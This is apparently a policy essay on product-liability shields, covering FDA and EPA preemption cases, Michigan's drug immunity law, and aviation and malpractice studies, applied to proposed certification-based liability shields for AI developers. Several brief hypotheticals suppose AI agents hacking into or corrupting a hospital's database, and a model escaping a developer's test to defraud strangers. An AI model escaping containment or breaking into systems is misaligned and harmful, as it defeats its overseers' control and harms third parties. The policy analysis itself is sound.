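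Twelve years later, the Court considered a case about a Medtronic device with full approval. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to widen Charles Riegel's coronary artery, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. The label advised against using the catheter in arteries like Riegel's, and the doctor had inflated it beyond the stated limit. Riegel and his wife sued over the catheter's design and label, among other things. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court ruled 8–1 that the preemption clause barred those claims. The FDA had judged the catheter safe enough, and Medtronic couldn't make changes that affected its safety without permission. A verdict requiring a safer catheter would have added a state requirement to the federal ones.

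The same clause therefore left Medtronic open to one lawsuit and protected it from the other, because the FDA had reviewed the second device more thoroughly. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through the shortcut and gave only 32 premarket approval, which carries the stronger protection.

Even full approval doesn't block every claim. A state can still award damages when a manufacturer breaks a federal rule, such as by building a device differently from the approved design. Lawyers call these parallel claims because the state duty matches the federal one.

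Updates are a weak point because a changed device gets the full liability shield even though the FDA can approve the change on much less evidence than it required for the original. In 2004 the FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a thinner lead for implanted defibrillators, as a change to an older lead and without new human trials. About 268,000 people had received one by October 2007, when Medtronic stopped selling it because the wires were breaking. A federal judge dismissed the resulting lawsuits under *Riegel* and an appeals court agreed, although Medtronic chose to settle most of them.

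### Prescription drugs and the power to change a label

The FDA examines new drugs at least as thoroughly as high-risk devices, yet manufacturers of brand-name drugs have only a weak shield against lawsuits. The strength of the shield therefore depends on more than the depth of review.

Diana Levine, a professional musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine in April 2000. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, a drug for nausea, straight into her vein, a method called IV push. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. A slow drip from a hanging bag would have nearly eliminated the risk. The label warned of gangrene and amputation but did not specifically warn about IV push. A jury awarded Levine $7.4 million.

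Wyeth, the manufacturer, replied that it couldn't obey both the jury and the FDA, which had approved the label. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3 in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). An FDA rule lets a drug manufacturer strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards, so Wyeth could have done what Vermont law required. The majority held that the manufacturer, rather than the FDA, is always responsible for the drug's label.

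Two years later, patients who had taken generic drugs lost a similar case. Doctors prescribed Reglan, a digestive drug, to Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy, and pharmacists gave them the generic version. Both women took it for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe movement disorder. Studies have found the disorder in up to 29 percent of people who take the drug that long. Mensing and Demahy sued the generic manufacturers for inadequate warnings.

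Since 1984, generic manufacturers have been able to skip clinical trials if they show that their drug is equivalent to an approved one. In exchange, their labels must match the brand-name label. The FDA reads this as a continuing duty of "sameness," so these manufacturers couldn't strengthen a warning by themselves. They could have asked the FDA to seek a change to the brand-name label, but in *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), five of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled that this option wasn't enough to keep the lawsuits alive. They held that federal law overrides state law when a company can't satisfy state law without the government's "special permission and assistance." The majority conceded that the result would make little sense to the two women suing, who could have pursued their claims if their pharmacists had given them the brand-name drug, Reglan.

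Karen Bartlett sued over a generic drug's design instead of its label. She had taken sulindac, a painkiller, for a sore shoulder. A rare reaction destroyed the skin on about two-thirds of her body and left her nearly blind, and a New Hampshire jury awarded her $21 million. The Supreme Court threw out the award 5–4 in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013). A generic drug must have the same active ingredient and label as the original, so the manufacturer could change neither. A lower court had suggested that the manufacturer could obey both federal and state law if it stopped selling sulindac. The majority replied that if leaving the market counted as obeying both laws, the two would almost never conflict.

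The generic manufacturers thus got a strong shield after a review that, like the 510(k) process, mostly checks equivalence. This kind of implied preemption depends on whether the law left the company free to make its product safer, and it didn't here. The rule makes some economic sense, because damages can't induce a company to add a warning that the law forbids. But damages could still induce it to withdraw a drug that does more harm than good, and *Bartlett* removed that incentive. About nine in ten American prescriptions are for generics. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic manufacturers strengthen their warnings, which would probably have exposed them to lawsuits again, but it dropped the plan in 2018.

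Brand-name manufacturers can still escape liability if the FDA would have refused the warning. Merck tried to prove this when more than 500 people who had taken its osteoporosis drug Fosamax sued over unusual fractures of the thighbone. The FDA had rejected a warning that Merck proposed in 2008, but that warning referred to "stress fractures," which are usually minor. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court required a manufacturer to show that it had fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA had responded that it would not approve the warning. A judge rather than a jury decides whether the manufacturer has shown this.

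The *Albrecht* rule also gives manufacturers a reason to report new dangers to the FDA. A manufacturer that reports a danger and proposes a clear warning either gets the warning approved or, if the FDA rejects it, gets a defense. A manufacturer that doesn't report the danger gets no protection. Most of the safe harbors in AI bills would reward a company for holding a certificate or publishing a document, and few would require it to report dangers to a regulator first.

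### Roundup and the return to express preemption

In June 2026 the Court extended the reasoning of *Riegel* to pesticides. John Durnell had used Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller, for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approves pesticide labels, had repeatedly concluded since 1991 that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer. But an arm of the World Health Organization classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen in 2015, and a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's 2020 decision on the chemical.

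The pesticide law has a preemption clause much like the one for devices, but it covers only labeling and packaging. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that an approved label is itself a federal requirement. Monsanto had to use that label, so Missouri couldn't demand a different one. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called *Riegel* "dispositive." The majority distinguished *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), in which the Court had left open whether farmers could proceed with claims that a pesticide stunted their crops. The majority said the EPA reviews a label's safety claims but had not reviewed whether that pesticide worked. On this reading, the shield covers only what the agency examined.

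Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued in dissent that approval of a label isn't final even for the EPA. In 1999 the agency approved a Roundup label and then fined Monsanto because the product could leak onto people who followed the label. Jackson also found at least six occasions when the EPA had let manufacturers add cancer warnings without prior approval. The majority read the rules differently and added that even if Monsanto had been free to add a cancer warning, it wouldn't matter, because the EPA didn't require one. So under an express clause, a company can keep its shield even if it could have warned people voluntarily, which was the reason Wyeth lost its case.

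The ruling ends claims like Durnell's that Roundup needed a cancer warning, but states may still restrict or ban the product. The law firm Dechert (2026) expects the reasoning to extend beyond pesticides to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods, which are covered by similar clauses. No such clause covers prescription drugs, so *Levine* still governs them.

| Product | What the agency reviews | Can an injured person sue for a stronger warning? |
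|---|---|---|
| Device cleared through the 510(k) shortcut | Equivalence to an older device | Usually yes |
| Device with premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness | No, unless the manufacturer broke a federal rule |
| Brand-name prescription drug | Safety and effectiveness | Yes, unless a fully informed FDA refused the warning |
| Generic prescription drug | Equivalence to the brand-name drug | Usually no |
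| Pesticide | Safety, and sometimes whether it works | No, if the EPA approved the label without the warning |

### Should juries defer to the agency?

Supporters of preemption say that the FDA considers everyone a product affects, while a jury sees only one person it hurt. The FDA once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those who used it survived, because the alternatives were worse. Justice Scalia wrote in *Riegel* that the patients who benefit from a device "are not represented in court." Juries in fifty states can also disagree, and a manufacturer can't easily sell one product with fifty labels. If it responds by listing every conceivable danger, which is called overwarning, doctors may overlook the serious ones or stop prescribing a useful drug.

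Lawsuits can also drive a good product off the market. The manufacturer of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects. Large studies found no such effect, and the FDA never withdrew its approval. American women had no approved drug for morning sickness until 2013, when the same combination of ingredients returned under another name.

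Opponents of preemption point out that the FDA relies mostly on the manufacturer's data and decides before most of the evidence exists. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74 percent chance of having no cases. If five million people then take the drug, about 500 will suffer liver failure. The FDA could reasonably approve such a drug and still need someone to notice the problem afterwards. Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter in *Riegel*, quoted a former FDA chief counsel who had written that even the most thorough regulation may miss a product's dangers, and that FDA approval and tort liability gave consumers separate layers of protection.

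Levine's case supports both sides. The label already described the danger, and the physician assistant exceeded the recommended dose and kept injecting after Levine complained of pain. IV push can relieve a patient faster than a drip, and the FDA had left the choice between the two to clinicians. A jury that sees a musician who lost an arm may give little weight to the patients who got quick relief.

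But the agency's record on Phenergan was poor. In 1987 it suggested different warnings about injection into an artery. Wyeth submitted a revised label the next year, but according to the Supreme Court, the FDA didn't respond. In 1996 it told Wyeth to keep the existing wording, without mentioning the revision. The trial court found evidence of at least 20 similar amputations since the 1960s and concluded that the FDA had given the dangers of IV push no more than passing attention. In September 2009, six months after Levine won in the Supreme Court, the FDA required a boxed warning, its strongest kind, about gangrene from the injected drug. The FDA might have required the warning without the lawsuit, but it had been approving Phenergan labels since 1955.

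### What lawsuits bring to light

Discovery, in which a company has to hand over documents, can also uncover information that a regulator doesn't have. In *Levine*, Justice John Paul Stevens noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the agency does, especially after the drugs go on the market.

The best-known example is Vioxx, a Merck painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after one of the company's own trials showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The lawsuits that followed made many company documents public. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, who had advised plaintiffs, used them for a 2008 article about trials of Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. In an internal analysis from April 2001, Merck counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients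 on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on a placebo. That July, according to the article, Merck sent the FDA a different analysis that made the gap look smaller. Merck denied misleading anyone.

Merck had already withdrawn the drug, so the lawsuits didn't get it off the market, but they showed what the company had known and when. That information helps regulators and doctors decide what to ask for next time. Documents from a lawsuit against an AI developer could similarly reveal that it had skipped a precaution that couldn't otherwise be checked.

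But courts are an unreliable source of this information. It arrives years late, and companies often settle on condition that the documents stay secret. Lawyers also look for evidence that helps a client, so they have little reason to investigate a danger that hurts few people or one where there is no wealthy defendant to sue. Statistical studies are needed to determine whether liability makes products safer overall, since a few famous cases can't show that.

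### Michigan's immunity law

Michigan went further than any other state. A 1995 law made drug manufacturers immune from product liability suits if the FDA had approved the drug and its label and the manufacturer had complied with that approval. Under a rule like this, Levine would have lost before trial. Supporters hoped the law would keep pharmaceutical jobs in the state, but in 2007 Pfizer announced it was closing its Ann Arbor research center, which employed about 2,100 people. The immunity wasn't enough to keep those jobs. Pfizer was cutting jobs worldwide, however, so the closure doesn't prove that the immunity had no effect.

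Michigan's law took away a manufacturer's immunity if it had bribed an official, or had withheld or misrepresented information that would have led the FDA to refuse or withdraw approval. But in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), a case about bone screws, the Supreme Court ruled that people can't sue under state law for fraud against the FDA, because policing that fraud is the agency's job. A federal appeals court applied this ruling to Michigan's law in 2004. Injured people could then use the exception to immunity only if the FDA itself had found fraud, which it rarely does. Another appeals court disagreed in 2006, and the Supreme Court split 4–4 on the question in 2008, which left the disagreement in place.

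Many injured people therefore couldn't use the exception even if they had evidence of deception. When Michigan's own attorney general sued Merck to recover public money spent on Vioxx, alleging that the company had misrepresented the drug's safety, a state appeals court held in 2011 that the immunity barred that claim too.

Michigan repealed the immunity in 2023, effective early 2024. Drugs there now fall under the state's general rule for products, which presumes a manufacturer isn't liable if it met government standards, but lets plaintiffs rebut that presumption.

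Michigan's experience shows more about how a liability shield affects compensation than about how it affects deterrence. The state has only about 3 percent of the country's population, and drug companies sell the same products everywhere. A manufacturer that was immune in Michigan could still be sued in the other 49 states, so it had almost as much reason to be careful as before. Michigan's residents benefited from that caution but couldn't collect damages themselves. A nationwide shield for AI developers would leave no states where lawsuits could encourage the same caution.

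### Which AI review comes close

In *Riegel*, an independent agency had judged the safety of a specific design before anyone could sell it. The agency could refuse approval, and the manufacturer had to report serious injuries and get permission for later changes that affected safety. No review of general-purpose AI models in the United States has all of these features. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested some advanced models before release, but under voluntary agreements that gave them no power to block a release. A company that publishes its own safety plan has had even less scrutiny than Medtronic did in the 20-hour review of its pacemaker lead.

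The closest match is the FDA's review of medical devices that use AI. The agency has authorized more than a thousand of them, nearly all through the 510(k) process or other routes less demanding than premarket approval. Under *Lohr*, most patients injured by these devices should therefore still be able to sue.

Private certification of AI models could fall anywhere on this scale, depending on whether the certifier judges the system's safety or only compares its paperwork with what other companies do. The scope of the review also matters, since *Durnell* ties the shield to the claims that the EPA examined. By the same logic, a certificate based on tests for hacking might justify a shield in the case of the hospital whose database an AI agent corrupted, but not in a case about a chatbot and a suicide.

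An exception for companies that mislead their reviewer would need careful drafting. If the exception were in a state law and the reviewer were a federal agency, *Buckman* might prevent the hospital from using it, even if the developer had hidden its test logs. Congress could avoid the problem by writing the exception into federal law and letting injured people use it in court.

Updates would be the hardest part to copy, because the FDA wants an approved device to stay largely the same, while AI developers change their models constantly. In 2022 Congress partly solved this problem for devices by letting manufacturers get advance approval for planned changes, so that software can improve within agreed limits without a new application each time. But a developer that discovers its AI agent is hacking into hospitals shouldn't have to wait for permission to stop it. A sensible regulator would let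 the developer add safeguards at once, as the FDA lets brand-name drug manufacturers strengthen their warnings. Like Wyeth, a developer with that freedom couldn't argue that federal law had stopped it from making its product safer.

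## What studies have measured when liability was reduced

How much lawsuits affect care depends on how often victims sue, how often they win, and what else keeps a company careful, so theory can't settle the question. To measure the effect, researchers look for laws that reduced liability for some people but not for others, and compare how the two groups' accident rates changed. Most of these natural experiments come from private aviation and medicine. Nearly all involve shields granted without conditions, so they can show how much a shield reduces care but not how much a required safety practice would increase it.

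### Old planes and new ones

American manufacturers sold about 18,000 private planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits for the decline. These planes can fly for half a century, so a family could sue Cessna over a plane it built in the 1940s. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ends a manufacturer's liability for a plane with fewer than 20 seats once the plane is 18 years old. About two-thirds of the planes in use were already past that age.

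Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes because of liability, and both resumed soon after the Act passed. The economy was also growing, which must have helped.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) studied how the Act affected safety. A manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any sudden change in accidents at that age has to come from pilots and owners. Helland and Tabarrok expected pilots to become more careful because they could no longer count on the manufacturer to pay for a crash. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss.

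Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 working paper found that the yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11 percent, from roughly 7.4 to 6.6 per 1,000 planes. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a blog post by Tabarrok, gives 13.6 percent for the published version. The working paper found almost the same drop among planes that turned 18 in the years after 1994. The drop disappeared when the economists ran the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987.

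It's a little surprising that losing the right to sue would make pilots more careful, since they were already risking their own lives. The change seems to be partly because people flew less. Owners kept about 5 percent fewer of the affected planes in active use, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by two-thirds, although the survey behind those figures covers only two years after the Act. The study counts accidents per plane rather than per hour flown, so less flying would lower the accident rate even if each hour were no safer.

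The study's main limitation for judging an AI shield is that it deliberately holds the manufacturer's care constant, while an AI shield could make developers less careful. The Act largely preserved manufacturers' incentive to design new planes carefully, because they are still liable for a plane's first 18 years.

Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by keeping old planes in the air. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. They conclude that this increase cut sales of new planes by 90 percent, and that the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Liability probably doesn't explain the whole collapse in sales, since the early 1980s also brought a recession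 and very high interest rates. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would apply to AI if lawsuits delayed a safer model and left customers using the old one. However, a new AI model is usually also more capable, and may be dangerous in new ways.

### Implants and other medical devices

Liability can also fall on a company that has little to do with the harm. When a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Large suppliers earned very little from implant materials compared with what lawsuits could cost them, so they stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found a large drop in implant innovation as a result, but no significant change in patents on the polymers.

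Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which protects suppliers of implant materials and parts as long as they deliver what the contract specified. Patients can still sue the company that made the implant. The study supports the reasoning behind the Act because it shows that suppliers' fear of liability can stop other companies' products. But it measured a drop in innovation when liability rose, which doesn't show how much innovation returns when liability falls. It also measured inventions rather than patients' health, and some of the implants that never reached patients might have been as bad as the ones that started the lawsuits. For AI, the result supports exempting suppliers such as cloud providers, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill does. It gives much weaker support for protecting the developer, whose position is closer to the implant manufacturer's.

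Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied lawsuits against device manufacturers themselves, following 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a mass lawsuit, it became about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device of the same kind. The drop among its competitors in that category was about half as large. The slowdown didn't spread to other kinds of device, and it ended within about two years of the lawsuit.

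Devices that companies introduced during and after litigation seemed safer. Reports of problems with them were less likely to involve death or injury, and the companies filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits. But nobody knows how many patients used each device, so the rate of harm per patient is unknown.

A typical lawsuit lasted about seven years. Galasso and Luo suggest that companies delay improving a device during a lawsuit partly because a redesign can look like an admission that the old design was defective. An AI developer facing a lawsuit would have the same worry about adding a safeguard. A legislature could address that worry without a liability shield by keeping later safety improvements out of evidence.

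The same study also examined the effects of the *Riegel* ruling, which blocked most suits over the design of devices with full FDA approval. Lawsuits over those devices fell compared with lawsuits over high-risk devices cleared through the shorter 510(k) process. The remaining suits no longer slowed new products, perhaps because they were mostly about manufacturing mistakes. The study didn't test whether fully approved devices became more dangerous after *Riegel*, which would matter most for an AI liability shield.

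It did find that lawsuits depend heavily on public information. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers report problems to an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports. Reports in the public database made a lawsuit more likely, while reports in the unpublished one had no effect. An AI developer whose incidents never become public may therefore already be fairly well shielded from lawsuits.

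Earlier work found that liability can encourage safer technology. Galasso and Luo reported in 2017 that companies patented fewer medical devices in states that reduced doctors' liability than in other states. The likely reason is that doctors who worry less about lawsuits buy less equipment that prevents mistakes. A shield covering businesses that use AI as well as its developers could similarly shrink the market for safety tools.

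### Doctors and hospitals

Medicine has by far the most evidence, because most states have limited malpractice suits since the 1970s and hospitals keep detailed records. Studies most often examine caps on damages for pain and suffering. Patients can still recover their medical bills and lost income, so these caps are much milder than most of the shields in AI bills.

*First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod 2006, published in 2008) used American birth records from 1989 to 2001 to compare births in the same counties before and after states changed their malpractice laws. Caps on damages raised preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding, by 6 percent and cesarean sections by about 5 percent. Doctors earn roughly twice as much for a cesarean as for a normal delivery, so less fear of lawsuits may have made them quicker to operate. Caps had no effect on complications that doctors can't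 prevent, such as breech births, which makes it more likely that doctors' behavior explains the result.

A different reform had the opposite effect. Traditionally, a patient harmed by several parties could collect the full damages from any one of them, usually the hospital, which had the most money. Some states changed this rule so that a defendant has to pay everything only if it bears at least half of the blame. Preventable complications then fell by 13 percent and cesareans by 7 percent. Currie and MacLeod argue that doctors took more care because they had become more likely to pay for their own mistakes and less likely to pay for other people's.

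Neither reform changed how many babies were in poor condition at birth. States also tended to adopt several reforms together, and the harmful effect of caps weakened when the economists tested each reform separately. *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?* (Yang, Studdert and Subramanian, 2012) found no link between bad birth outcomes and either tort reforms or the price of malpractice insurance.

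The strongest evidence that damage caps make care less safe comes from hospitals. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found more preventable injuries after states adopted caps. The study compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that didn't, and preventable injuries rose by 10 to 15 percent, according to law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom's 2015 Jotwell review of a draft. Deaths didn't rise. The increase in injuries was gradual, so studies covering only the first year or two could have missed it.

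The data came from hospital billing records, which miss many injuries, and something else may have changed in those five states at the same time. Engstrom also found it surprising that caps had any effect. Only about 2 percent of patients injured by negligence ever sue, and a doctor's insurance premium usually doesn't depend on that doctor's own record. Because the financial threat is so weak, caps should in theory reduce deterrence very little. But doctors dislike being sued no matter who pays, and a settlement goes on a national record that hospitals can check.

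Most other studies find no effect. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Of 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of avoidable hospital stays found a link. An editorial in the same issue, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that the review pooled studies of legal changes, some of them subtle, with studies of other measures of liability, such as claims and insurance premiums, which could hide a real effect. Doctors often don't know their state's law, so a subtle reform may not change their behavior even if a big one would.

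In a newer and larger review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) assessed more than 100 findings and similarly concluded that caps generally reduce the risk of being sued without harming patients. Caps also seem to attract doctors to a state, at least in some circumstances. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members would benefit from caps, funded the work. Some results in the review point the other way, including a 2012 study in which deaths from medical and surgical complications rose after caps. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a study can find no effect because its data are too imprecise, and that few of these studies use recent methods that correct a bias in comparing states that changed their laws at different times.

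Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied something closer to full immunity. Active-duty members of the American military can't sue over negligent care in military hospitals, but their family members can, and so can anyone who goes to a civilian hospital. When the military closed hospitals on some bases, active-duty patients who switched to civilian hospitals gained the right to sue. Frakes and Gruber estimate that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. Apparently some of the care that doctors provided for fear of lawsuits did little good.

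This is the best evidence that a strong shield can be harmless, but the setting is unusual. Military doctors answer to a chain of command, and they treat patients who can sue alongside patients who can't. A hospital is unlikely to keep separate safety procedures for soldiers and their spouses. As with Michigan's immunity for drug companies, the protected patients may have benefited from precautions taken because other people could sue.

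No-fault laws for car accidents provide a rough test of a no-fault fund. New Zealand and Quebec replaced lawsuits over car accidents with automatic compensation, and Engstrom reports that some researchers found a marked increase in road deaths there. Studies of American states used better statistical methods and found no effect, but most of those states still allowed lawsuits for serious injuries.

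### When protection depends on meeting a standard

None of those reforms required a doctor to do anything in return. A few laws come closer to the bargain that AI bills propose.

A doctor who follows accepted professional practice usually isn't negligent, so following it already works like the condition for a liability shield. Many states used to judge doctors against local practice and later switched to a national standard. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found signs that care improved when the law began to expect more of doctors. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement came in areas where care had been poor, with no detectable change where it was already good. Frakes and Jena found no decline in quality after reforms that allowed a lower standard, or after caps on damages.

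This suggests that a legal standard can improve safety if it demands more than people are already doing. Similarly, if the leading AI developers helped write a certification standard around their current practices, safety would improve somewhat at other companies but not at their own. But the medical standard existed because the profession had spent decades learning which treatments work, and AI developers have much less knowledge to put into a standard.

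Ohio offered companies an explicit trade in 2018. Its Data Protection Act gives a business an affirmative defense against tort claims over a data breach if the business had a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The program's requirements depend on the business's size and the sensitivity of its data. When the framework changes, the business has a year to update its program. Utah passed a similar law in 2021, and Connecticut passed a weaker one that protects companies only from punitive damages.

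Ohio's condition is stricter than a certificate in that the business has to prove in court that it maintained and complied with its program. A company that wrote an excellent policy but ignored it should lose the defense, and the plaintiff can demand internal documents to check whether the company followed its policy. The law therefore keeps some pressure on companies to take precautions that an outside certifier couldn't see.

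The number of companies that have accepted Ohio's offer is difficult to measure because they don't register or apply for approval, and they have to show that they qualify only after someone sues. Many businesses also follow these frameworks because customers, insurers or regulators insist on it, so counting every company that complies would overstate the law's effect. Comparing breaches in Ohio with breaches elsewhere is also difficult, because an Ohio company with customers in other states can face lawsuits there. Other states have copied the law, but that isn't evidence that it has made anyone's data safer.

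### Why the results differ

| Legal change | Who could best prevent the harm | Safety condition | Measured effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability for planes over 18 years old | Pilots and owners | None | 11% to 14% fewer accidents |
| Damage caps, childbirth | Doctors and hospitals | None | No change, or 6% more preventable complications |
| Damage caps, hospitals generally | Doctors and hospitals | None | Usually no change, but 10% to 15% more avoidable injuries in Zabinski and Black's draft |
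| Immunity in military hospitals | Doctors and hospitals | None | No measurable harm |
| Higher standard of care | Doctors and hospitals | Meeting the new standard | Some improvement where care had been poor |
| *Riegel* | Device manufacturers | Full FDA approval | Fewer lawsuits, but Galasso and Luo didn't test safety |

Reducing liability made people safer in the case where those who lost the right to sue could also prevent the accident. Some AI harms are like this. A company that gives an AI agent access to its own accounts can limit what the agent may spend, and might do so sooner if it couldn't sue the developer. But a hospital whose database is corrupted by somebody else's agent has no control over how anyone trains or uses that agent. It can improve its login software, but it already has good reasons to do that.

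Other oversight probably explains many of the results that show no effect. Doctors need licenses, hospitals review their mistakes, and most people in medicine don't want to hurt anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration sets rules for planes and pilots regardless of liability law. When lawsuits are only one of several reasons to be careful, removing some lawsuits shouldn't change much. AI developers have reputations to protect and employees who care about safety, but no American regulator licenses their models, so a shield would remove a larger share of the pressure on them to be careful.

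A malpractice insurer pays nearly all of a doctor's damages and seldom raises that doctor's premiums afterwards. A large AI developer would probably pay much of the cost of a serious lawsuit itself, so its managers should respond more than doctors do to both liability and reductions in it.

### What to expect from AI

The evidence is most useful for frequent harms that victims can trace to a particular system, such as an agent deleting a customer's files or making payments without permission. If AI resembles medicine, a modest cap on damages would increase these harms by 0 to 15 percent. A complete shield could cause more harm than a cap, especially if no regulator supervises the company.

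Those figures give a rough target for a conditional shield. If removing the threat of lawsuits raises harm by 10 to 15 percent, the required practices must cut harm by about 9 to 13 percent to break even. A decent set of tests and access controls might easily do that at a careless company. But at a company that already had them, the requirement would add nothing, and the shield would only increase harm.

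Legislators could find out within a few years how a liability shield affected frequent harms, provided that developers had to report incidents consistently before it took effect. Without those earlier reports, they would have nothing to compare the later figures with. They would also need reports from companies that declined the shield, since those that accepted it may have been more careful to begin with.

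This method can't work for rare catastrophes, including any caused by AI, because it requires too many accidents. A study needs about 1,650 accidents in each of two equal-sized groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent difference between them. Helland and Tabarrok counted 1,778 plane accidents in 1993 alone, whereas American nuclear power has had one major accident.

Researchers also can't safely assume that frequent harms and catastrophes rise and fall together. In the hospitals Zabinski and Black studied, injuries rose after the caps but deaths didn't, so the common harm was a poor guide to the worst one even in the same hospitals. For AI, the precautions against the two kinds of harm may overlap even less. A spending limit stops an agent from emptying a customer's bank account but does nothing to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer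 could therefore have an excellent record on harms that can be counted while neglecting those that haven't happened yet.

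## Bills that offer protection for outside certification

Most of the shields economists have studied require nothing from the protected companies in return. In 2025 legislators began to propose shields that AI developers would have to earn by getting certified by an outside body. California's SB 813 offered one for about nine months before its author removed the shield, and a bill in Ohio still offers one. Both work much like the plan Dean Ball published in 2025.

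### Ball's proposal, step by step

A legislature sets up a commission that licenses private bodies to write safety standards and check that developers meet them. In the federal version, the commission's members include officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, plus outsiders whom Congress and the president appoint. Ball would let the commission license, investigate and expel private bodies, but not write general rules for AI companies.

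A developer that wants protection picks a licensed private body, adopts its standards and undergoes a yearly audit. In return, people hurt by somebody else's misuse of its models can't sue it in tort. The protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body can withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards. The commission also audits the private bodies and can revoke the license of any that has been negligent, for example by ignoring a client's violations. Every developer that body certified then loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong.

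The shield does not cover harm that starts inside the company. If a model escapes a developer's own test and defrauds strangers, Ball thinks the developer should probably face liability. The nonprofits suing OpenAI over escaped agents allege something similar.

The exceptions make this shield weaker than it looks. Suppose the market-research firm had told its AI agent to break into the hospital. If the developer had carelessly failed to follow up on worrying test logs, the hospital would collect nothing from it unless a court found the carelessness gross. But the hospital could collect if a manager had read the logs and released the agent anyway, because that would be reckless. Ball's plan therefore nearly limits developers' liability for misuse to cases where they were reckless.

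Ball takes the idea of competing private bodies largely from *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, and each company pays one of these regulators to oversee it. Competition should reward regulators that find cheaper or better methods, such as AI agents that monitor other AI systems. Hadfield and Clark would make every company choose a regulator, while Ball would let developers decline and stay under ordinary tort law.

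Ball regards that choice as a market test of certification against lawsuits. It's an odd test, because developers make the choice, not the people they might hurt. If most developers chose certification, we would learn that it costs them less than lawsuits, but not whether that's because it prevents accidents or because it stops victims from collecting damages.

### Should developers pay for misuse?

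Ball compares AI with the telephone network and the electricity grid. People who lose money to a phone scam can't sue the phone company, and nobody expects a power company to pay for crimes committed with its electricity. These companies remain liable for their own failures, such as a badly maintained power line that starts a fire. Ball expects AI to underlie so much of life that holding developers liable for its misuse would amount to holding them liable for the harms of civilization.

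However, a power company can't tell what its customers do with electricity, while an AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for people who make them. Ball's list of useful safeguards includes monitoring and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). The economic case for making a company pay for harm is much stronger when the company can prevent it cheaply. Ball also points out that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. AI developers aren't regulated that heavily, and Ball's scheme would be voluntary.

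A second worry is foreseeability. Courts generally hold a company liable only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen, and Ball doubts that this limits liability when the product is intelligence. If humans still had the minds of apes, and someone found a spring whose water gave them human intelligence, should the person who sells the water be liable for everything anyone does with that intelligence from then on?

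The answer is surely no, but negligence law wouldn't require it. A victim would also have to show that a reasonable seller would have taken some precaution, and that the precaution would have prevented the harm. The problem is more serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Their developers can't monitor users or stop them from removing safeguards. A plaintiff could always argue that keeping the weights private would have been safer, so Ball fears negligence would become strict liability for these models.

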